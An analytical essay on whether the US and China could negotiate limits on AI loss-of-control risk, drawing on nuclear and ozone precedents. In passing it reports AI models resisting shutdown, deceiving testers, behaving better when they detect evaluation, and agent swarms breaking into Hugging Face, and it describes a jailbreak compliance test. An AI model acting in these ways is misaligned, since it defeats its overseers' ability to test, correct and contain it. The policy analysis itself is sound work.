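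*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research. Both companies race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems already ahead of safety research stay dangerous until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

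Each country also contains competing interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also competes at home, in elections every four years. A president could lose an election over a restriction that made the country safer. The companies that would have to slow down can also resist, and the two-country model leaves them out.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

In a trust dilemma, a country has the best reason to believe its rival when it can check what the rival is doing. To verify a limit on AI, it would have to establish that nobody in the other country is secretly training a model more powerful than the agreement allows.

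Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods for verification do not work yet. They think direct access, such as inspecting data centres, can often replace these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows its starting framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. It also considers evidence from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and mechanisms built into chips.

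Politics rules out much of the access inspectors would need, at least for now. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. The two governments might accept a weaker check, such as counting the chips in a data centre, because inspectors would not need to see the weights, but a count would not show what the chips are computing.

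The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the country inspected. This is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy, as with AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on this work in *The Manhattan Trap* and expect a treaty on all AI to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would be distinct from ordinary AI and no economy would depend on it yet.

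That was easier to believe in 2024. By 2026 the companies trying to build superintelligence were selling their frontier models to hundreds of millions of people, so inspectors would be examining the most valuable part of a large business.

Secrecy makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a developer can hide what it has built, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival reacts. Chinese officials were reminded of this when the encryption discoveries of December 2026 turned out to come from unreleased models.

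Trust between two governments might not be enough. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The American think tank IFP suggests a smaller first step, in which the US government would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Engineers could then test these methods before Trump and Xi had to decide on any limit.

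### Why asking can look weak

A government that asks for something in a negotiation can expect to give something in return, as the United States did at Woodside for help against fentanyl. A president who says he is frightened of losing control of AI shows the other side that he might make concessions to get it to hold back, or might hold back even if it doesn't.

Critics at home may also attack a leader who raises the danger with a rival. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) criticised the company's proposal and praised Trump's instincts on the subject. Trump had publicly dismissed fears of extinction, which would make it awkward for him to raise them with Xi.

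After the talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He was asking China for warnings without sounding worried, while also claiming that the US was ahead. He described the proposal as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty, so neither side had to admit to fearing its own technology.

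This works for an alert channel, which requires little sacrifice. A limit on frontier models is harder to present this way, because a leader has to explain why his country should give up something valuable. Xi can speak about human control more freely than Trump, but until he names a limit, he isn't offering to give anything up either.

### Chips, trade and Taiwan

According to Stanciuc, Beijing's most consistent goal has been relief from American export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the September AI talks excluded both subjects.

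Excluding chips made a small agreement easier because the two countries didn't have to settle the hardest dispute first. Four days later, China accepted the dialogue and the incident channel despite the exclusion. But leaving chips out also removed the most obvious thing the United States could offer in exchange for a real limit or inspections.

In November the US government tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, and the Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the two main parts of the rule:

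- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China and certain other countries, if its computing power is above a set threshold.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule treats as places where chips are more likely to be diverted. American companies are exempt if they report monthly.

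Trump left for Asia to meet Xi that same day. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department restricted China's computing power while he was negotiating with China on AI safety. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the Americans wanted both safety talks and a larger lead, which is close to how Bessent himself describes the policy.

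The timing may have had little to do with Xi. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Members of Congress had also been pressing for tougher rules. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House had passed a bill on remote access and that senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China. If that proposal became law, Trump would find it harder to offer chips in a deal with Xi.

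Offering China AI chips might persuade it to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, but the chips would also help Chinese companies train more powerful models, and the United States could not take them back if the agreement failed. China doesn't seem very interested in the chips it can already buy. The best one available under licence is Nvidia's H200. Reuters reported in November that Bessent saw few orders for it and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

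Unlike loss of control, trade disputes also have deadlines, and officials planning a short meeting usually put issues with deadlines first. The tariff truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were both due to end on 10 November. Whether the truce would continue then appeared to depend on the presidents' meeting in Miami in December.

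A dispute over Taiwan could stop US-China talks on AI altogether. China claims the island, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to the island. Climate change and nuclear war are shared dangers too, so there is little reason to think that China would treat talks on AI differently.

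### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Many Americans who worry about losing control of AI still want their country to stay ahead of China. Others think staying ahead achieves nothing, because no country would benefit from building AI that can't be controlled.

Katzke and Futerman argue for the second view from the usual reason for racing, which is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with a slower rise. A sudden jump would leave engineers very little time to learn to control the system. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the jump coming might attack the data centres before it happened.

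Katzke and Futerman describe how much harm a race could do, but they take no position on the probability of losing control. They also describe a case where a government would race despite the risk. In this case, American leaders believe there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Given these beliefs, they build it. But if the 20% were entirely a risk of Chinese dominance, and they thought extinction more than twice as bad as dominance, they would do better to hold back.

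Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that, to succeed, an American government project would have to stay ahead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, keep control of its own AI and prevent a seizure of power at home. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as high. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are firmer evidence that developers can lose track of their systems, though those agents did not escape permanently.

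The main reply is that a company two years ahead could spend six months on extra tests and still be first. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that tighter chip controls and action against copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies would test models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents a similar case from IFP, which wants both a longer lead and better verification technology.

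Time matters for safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this is true even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they would also need time to finish it before the next generation of systems arrives.

Anthropic's evidence that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones is fairly strong, but most of it concerns misuse, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still deceive its developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

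There is much less evidence that a country with a lead will use it to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that expects a high enough risk moves a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either the research or the leader's rival catches up. A leader that thinks the risk is low keeps racing. American companies have been ahead for years, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The slowdowns that Amodei and Sam Altman announced in September are the best sign so far that leaders will use a lead to slow down, although their companies kept releasing models.

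A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American companies. If Anthropic spent six months on extra tests, OpenAI or Google could overtake it. The US government could make them all slow down together, but it rejects broad limits, partly because it wants to stay ahead of China.

Anthropic's own account of China's progress suggests that an American pause might reduce the American lead less than one would expect. The company says Chinese laboratories have kept close partly by copying American models. If so, a pause would leave them with less to copy, and they would slow down as they approached the American level, though they could still use the pause to catch up that far.

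In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead in AI at several months or more. That might be enough time for one careful round of testing, but hardly enough to align superintelligence.

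## How nuclear war and ozone loss reached leaders' agendas

Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Three months earlier, governments that had quarrelled for a decade over the ozone layer had agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying it. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents made a much smaller agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The order of events in each case helps to show what moved leaders, and which popular explanations rely on events that happened too late to have influenced them.

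### Reagan, Gorbachev and the fear of nuclear war

Ronald Reagan feared nuclear war before the events that people usually credit with changing his mind. In a radio address in April 1982 he said that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But he was also expanding American forces, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Over the following months, he came to want talks with its leaders more urgently.

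In June 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching "the dangerous 'red line'" of nuclear war through miscalculation. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, published Harriman's notes.

On 10 October Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must keep a deterrent and also make sure there was never a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched the film when ABC broadcast it in November.

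Earlier that month NATO had rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders had put some of their aircraft on alert. An American air force general decided not to raise his own forces' alert level in response. He acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

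Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that he and Reagan discussed the Soviet reaction several times during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. He said this in 2009, so his dates deserve some caution. Reagan's diary is better evidence. On 16 November he recorded a meeting with his secretary of state about a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" for direct contact with the Soviet government. The National Security Archive has also published this entry. Two days later Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them no American intended to do it.

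Reagan wrote the second diary entry on the day of a briefing about American plans for nuclear war. Around this time, his advisers told him that even a winnable war would kill at least 60 million people, according to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*. Ambinder's *Did the world almost end in 1983?* reports from the diary that by early 1984 he had decided nuclear policy was too important to leave to the Pentagon. That January he gave a speech calling for dialogue.

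The political scientist Beth Fischer used this sequence to argue that Reagan changed course more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. More ordinary factors could explain the timing. Reagan faced an election in 1984, his secretary of state had been urging talks since early 1983, and a president who had just expanded his forces could negotiate without looking weak.

Historians disagree more about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The CIA judged in 1984 that they saw no real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the evidence in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive describes a long debate over whether the Soviet government was afraid or "just huffing and puffing", and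 the historian Simon Miles has argued that Able Archer caused little alarm. The State Department removed war-scare documents from its official history after a court ruling in 2024, and the National Security Archive republished them.

This uncertainty matters less for explaining Reagan, who believed the reports. Jones and colleagues quote his reaction as "Really scary".

Research on nuclear winter came slightly too late to explain what Reagan wrote in November 1983. Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their main paper that December, calculating that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a severe freeze over much of the northern hemisphere. Other scientists soon calculated milder cooling. Reagan mentioned the idea in a 1985 interview, and Gorbachev said long afterwards that such research had been a great stimulus to him. Gorbachev's recollection is modest evidence, because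 statesmen may prefer to remember that they listened to scientists.

None of these shocks produced an agreement by itself. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks on 23 November 1983, as new American missiles reached West Germany. Andropov died the following February, and his successor died in March 1985, when Gorbachev took over. That November, Gorbachev and Reagan met in Geneva and jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This was a written commitment (level 4 on the scale of attention), but it did not require either country to give up any missiles.

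The December 1987 treaty was a limit with checks (level 5). It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them, watched by each other's inspectors.

Economic strain gave any Soviet leader a reason to want a cheaper arms race. The price of oil, the country's most valuable export, roughly halved in 1986. But earlier leaders had kept building missiles even though the economy had been slowing since the 1970s. Gorbachev accepted inspections that they had refused, agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and in early 1987 stopped insisting that Reagan first limit his missile defence programme. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 probably strengthened his wish for a deal, since he told Soviet viewers that it showed what an abyss nuclear war would open.

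Historians therefore have stronger evidence for Gorbachev's role than for the war scare's. Fear of nuclear war helps explain why Reagan wanted to talk, but without a new Soviet leader he would probably have had nobody willing to sign an agreement.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and especially aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that these gases drift high into the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Another researcher had already estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

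The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans responded to the threat of ozone loss by quickly cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the government banned CFCs from most sprays. Skin cancer was easy to picture, and giving up spray cans was no great hardship.

Diplomacy made no progress for years. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and Britain in particular protected Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned CFC aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they had since learned. The next year, the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban. This would cost American companies little because they had already complied.

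In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The "hole" soon covered an area the size of the United States. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had once told senators that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was "purely speculative", but in 1986 it backed an international freeze. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear. CFCs earned DuPont little, and it had made progress on substitutes, which it could sell abroad if other countries also had to stop using CFCs. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly finished developing substitutes.

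Reagan's own officials were still divided in 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts and the budget office did not. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers largely settled the argument by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA reached a similar conclusion:

| Effect on the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | The United States acts alone | All parties carry out the agreement |
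|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

By these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country acted. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The same analysis projected that 50% of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the agreement.

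The estimates depend on deaths projected as far ahead as 2165, and the EPA may have wanted the agreement to look good. Sunstein's argument holds even if the estimates are wrong, as long as officials believed that the bargain was excellent. Nobody in the late 1980s had produced a systematic analysis with the opposite conclusion.

Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to cut CFC use by 50% by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years and financial help, and countries that did not comply faced trade sanctions. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the agreement and global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

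The discovery of the ozone hole, the CFC substitutes and the favourable numbers all came within about three years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The hole can't have started the American campaign, which began in 1983, before the hole was reported. A scientific panel set up by NASA confirmed CFCs as the hole's main cause only in 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives most credit for the size of the cut to American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

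### Why the Kyoto Protocol fared worse

In both ozone loss and climate change, gases from many countries build up over decades, and no country can solve the problem alone. Yet the United States pressed for the Montreal agreement and rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries.

Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what each treaty seemed to offer Americans. Prominent analyses found that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it gained, even if every party complied. China and India had no obligation to cut emissions. Cutting emissions also meant changing how people drove and heated their homes, which is much harder than giving up spray cans. President George W. Bush opposed the protocol, saying it would seriously harm the economy and citing a Senate vote of 95 to 0 against such a deal.

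The United States supported controls on CFCs but resisted controls on greenhouse gases, while European governments did the reverse. Britain, which had led the resistance to CFC controls, became one of the keenest supporters of controls on greenhouse gases. Sunstein thinks this fits his account, because the commitments that many countries made at Kyoto suited their material interests. The reversal also counts against the idea that some governments simply care more about the planet.

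In a reply to a 2008 version of *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein relied too much on cost-benefit analysis, which Magraw considers unreliable, and played down important differences between ozone loss and climate change. He seems partly right, because officials who want a treaty can commission a favourable study, so political support may lead to such a study as well as result from it. In the ozone case, however, the study came while Reagan's officials were still arguing, and one participant called it a major break.

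Sunstein argued in 2012 that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly exceed the costs, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). On this view, a government can reject a badly designed agreement to address a danger and still gain from a better one.

### A year's work for one sentence

American officials wanted Xi Jinping to agree at Woodside in November 2023 that AI should never control nuclear weapons. One former official called such a pledge "low-hanging fruit" and said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Xi did not agree to it there, but he and Joe Biden agreed that their experts should discuss AI risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, kept discussing the nuclear question with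 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi.

Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests why such an easy promise failed. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its own nuclear decisions, so it had nothing new to offer in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it. Countries other than China also had doubts, and the United States had just removed similar wording from its own declaration on military AI so that they would sign.

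The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended later said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments' own accounts were politer but point the same way:

- The American government mentioned concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).
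- The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions, and that the United Nations should lead on AI governance, in a text translated by Geopolitechs.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the stalemate on the choice of delegates, saying that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also connect it with who attended. The choice of delegates can't be the whole explanation, because the American statement lists officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Governments also choose delegates to suit what they want to discuss. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang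 accepted the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

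Nobody outside the Chinese government knows exactly why it changed its mind. When reporters asked Sullivan that day, he told them to ask the Chinese (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He later explained in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) why the simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He wrote that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would separate China from its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language.

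Both governments could accept the sentence partly because it changed so little. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. Neither country had to cancel a programme or let in inspectors, and China, whose arsenal was much smaller but growing, did not have to discuss how many warheads it was building. Both governments published the same words about nuclear use, which makes this a written commitment (level 4). They have done less for the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after Shenzhen.

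The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ on riskier subjects. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve their safety, and develop military AI prudently. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all" but omits those points.

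Disaster is also possible when a human makes the final decision. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from a Swedish peace research institute, notes that efforts so far have concentrated on human control and that no framework deals specifically with AI and nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A leader who trusts a more persuasive AI system might believe a similar false warning, even though the decision would still be made by a human.

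The Lima statement does not mention AI systems escaping their developers' control, and it led to no further meetings. Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would continue the work. He later said he had urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that it hadn't seemed particularly interested. Both governments became interested again in spring 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still describes the 2024 statement as useful, perhaps mainly because it showed that the two countries could agree on something in this area.

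### How far the comparison with AI holds

In all three cases, a proposal existed well before leaders accepted it. Reagan had suggested abolishing medium-range missiles in 1981, six years before the treaty. American diplomats had asked for controls on CFCs for four years before Montreal, and for the pledge on nuclear decisions for a year before Lima. The alarms of 1983 and 1985 would have been much less useful if officials had started drafting proposals only then. This fits Kingdon's account of how problems reach the agenda.

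The United States pushed hardest for these agreements and expected to give up little. American companies had already removed CFCs from most sprays, the missile treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, and the Lima pledge repeated existing American policy. Vivid events seem to matter more when an agreement requires concessions, since the Lima pledge was reached without such an event.

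The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakened by what leaders already knew about the weapons. Reagan and Andropov could disagree about each other's intentions, but both knew that nuclear weapons worked because the United States had used two on Japanese cities in 1945. Experts still disagree about whether the worst outcome from AI is possible. Sullivan adds that missiles and warheads leave signatures that the other side can detect and count, while private companies develop AI in competition with each other. Reagan and Gorbachev could order their armies to destroy missiles, but Trump and Xi have no similar stock of superintelligent systems to give up, and the models closest to superintelligence belong to companies.

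Ozone loss was easier to establish than the risk of losing control of AI. Scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, and anyone who doubted the result could check it with another instrument. AI developers have no comparable way to measure their risk. They can test a model for deception, but some models detect that they are being tested and behave better, so the results may not show how they behave otherwise.

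Money may be the largest difference between CFCs and AI. The EPA's figure of $21 billion for controlling CFCs would be roughly $65 billion today, less than a tenth of what the five largest American investors in AI were due to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. DuPont could also hope to sell a substitute that cooled a refrigerator just as well, whereas no company has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would do everything its builders hope for.

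AI resembles ozone loss more than nuclear missiles in that a country's own companies could harm its citizens. Soviet missiles mainly endangered other countries. American CFCs helped to cause skin cancer in Americans, and an AI system that escaped an American company could harm Americans first. A government that believed the danger was large enough would therefore have reason to restrict its own companies before any treaty, as the United States did with aerosols in 1978. It would need to see that the benefits of doing so far exceeded the costs, as the EPA found for limits on CFCs. The closest estimate of this kind so far is Shulman and Thornley's, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

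## What would put loss of control on a summit agenda

In the nuclear and ozone cases, officials had a proposal ready years before leaders accepted it. People who worry about losing control of AI now have proposals, from joint tests of models to a ban on superintelligence. Trump and Xi have accepted one of the easiest, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but their governments did not mention loss of control in the text on AI they agreed in September.

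### Evidence that both governments accept

Leaders can discuss a danger more easily when neither suspects the other of inventing it. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said the original idea was to "build a shared evidence base" for governments that disagreed on the technical facts, according to China Daily. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests using the report's risk categories to frame the official talks. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, so officials working through the categories would reach it without either side having to explain why it had raised the subject. The weakness of this approach is that the American government was not on the published list of governments that nominated advisers to the latest edition.

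The United States and China already describe some of the risks in similar ways. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found common ground on both the risks and how to govern them. However, the documents don't show what officials would give up.

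Joint tests might persuade officials more than a report would, because officials tend to trust their own engineers. Both governments could download the same open-weight model, give it a long task, tell it halfway through that they were about to switch it off, and count how often it interfered with the shutdown. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and it would be hard for either to dismiss a result from its own laboratory as propaganda. Scott Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could start this way. But the result would be weak evidence about the most capable American models, which are closed.

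Even cooperative testing is hard to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating anything, and to leave access to American models out of the talks. They suggest discussing cybersecurity, help with weapons and reliability failures, so loss of control would have to be raised as a reliability failure.

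Shared evidence is also of limited use because the Chinese and American governments disagree less about what happened in experiments on AI models than about whether the results justify any restriction. China's regulator already accepts that models have resisted shutdown and deceived testers, and Trump's officials have read about the same experiments.

### How unofficial talks reach officials

Scientists and former officials from both countries also meet without speaking for their governments, in what diplomats call Track 2 dialogues. The best known on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together in Britain in October 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024. The red lines they proposed in Beijing included AI copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and deceiving its makers. *Confronting Catastrophic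 Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the scientists' conclusion that "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophic global outcomes from AI."

Two months later, ministers in Seoul warned of models that evade human oversight and copy themselves. That September, China's standards committee warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power. Officials may have taken the wording of both warnings from the scientists, though they could equally have read the research papers the scientists had read.

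Such texts reach officials mainly through the people who write them. Andrew Yao, one of the Chinese scientists, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and received a personal letter from Xi in June 2024. The Americans are often former officials who know whom to contact. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 by a retired FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council, a former head of AI strategy at a Pentagon centre and a China specialist. They made the American case on loss of control at two conferences and in private meetings with Chinese officials, researchers and company representatives.

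Such meetings let a government learn, without risking a public refusal, whether the other side would accept an idea. They also give it wording that has already survived the other side's objections.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. They have met in neutral countries, funded by two foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants published proposals, described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human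 control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Bessent has given three versions of the November understanding on military AI, which shows why the two countries need shared definitions.

Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. There is also little evidence that unofficial "Track 2" talks set an agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings and Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024, but that meeting went badly. The three Americans learned from the press during their April trip that AI was already on the summit agenda. Sullivan, who handled the subject for Biden, thinks there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Unofficial talks seem better at giving leaders language for a subject they have already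 decided to discuss than at persuading them to discuss it.

### An incident that forces attention

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was one. The Soviet government said nothing about it until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

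To put loss of control on a summit agenda, an incident would need to cause visible harm and leave clear evidence that no person had ordered it. There was clear evidence that no person had ordered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it did little visible harm. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents carried it out. It killed nobody and cut off no city's power. In the Australian case, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had seen any individual patient's records. Despite the limited damage, these incidents helped to produce a UN meeting and an American proposal for alerts.

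A worse incident might not draw attention to loss of control. Investigators could find that a criminal had stolen the model, or that an employee had given it careless instructions, and officials would then treat the incident as a familiar case of misuse or negligence. The company would have commercial reasons to agree. If the harm spread between the United States and China, each government would be tempted to blame the other. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew about them. If an agent built on one of those companies' models had shut down an American hospital that week, few people in Washington would have started by asking about its training.

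A reported near-miss involving AI and war can become an argument for paying less attention to loss of control. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world was too busy with "imaginary doomsday scenarios" to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. In The Guardian, Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender used a near-miss report to argue that policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Nobody had independently verified the report when Slashdot summarised their article in *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

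Some people still expect a serious accident to put loss of control on the agenda where warnings have failed. Relying on one is dangerous, partly because a system that can plan might avoid doing anything alarming until people could no longer stop it, leaving no useful warning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents that people could recover from, despite great losses, from those where recovery is impossible, and only preparation helps with the second kind. Panicked leaders may also choose a bad remedy or start a conflict over who was to blame.

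The Cuban missile crisis is the usual precedent for a crisis that pushes leaders to act. In 1962 American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the next year. The crisis could have ended in nuclear war before they had the chance. A 2024 article in Lawfare argues for building an AI hotline without waiting for a similar crisis.

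### Designing a usable incident channel

The September agreement to create a channel left most of its design open. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or what to do after one, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

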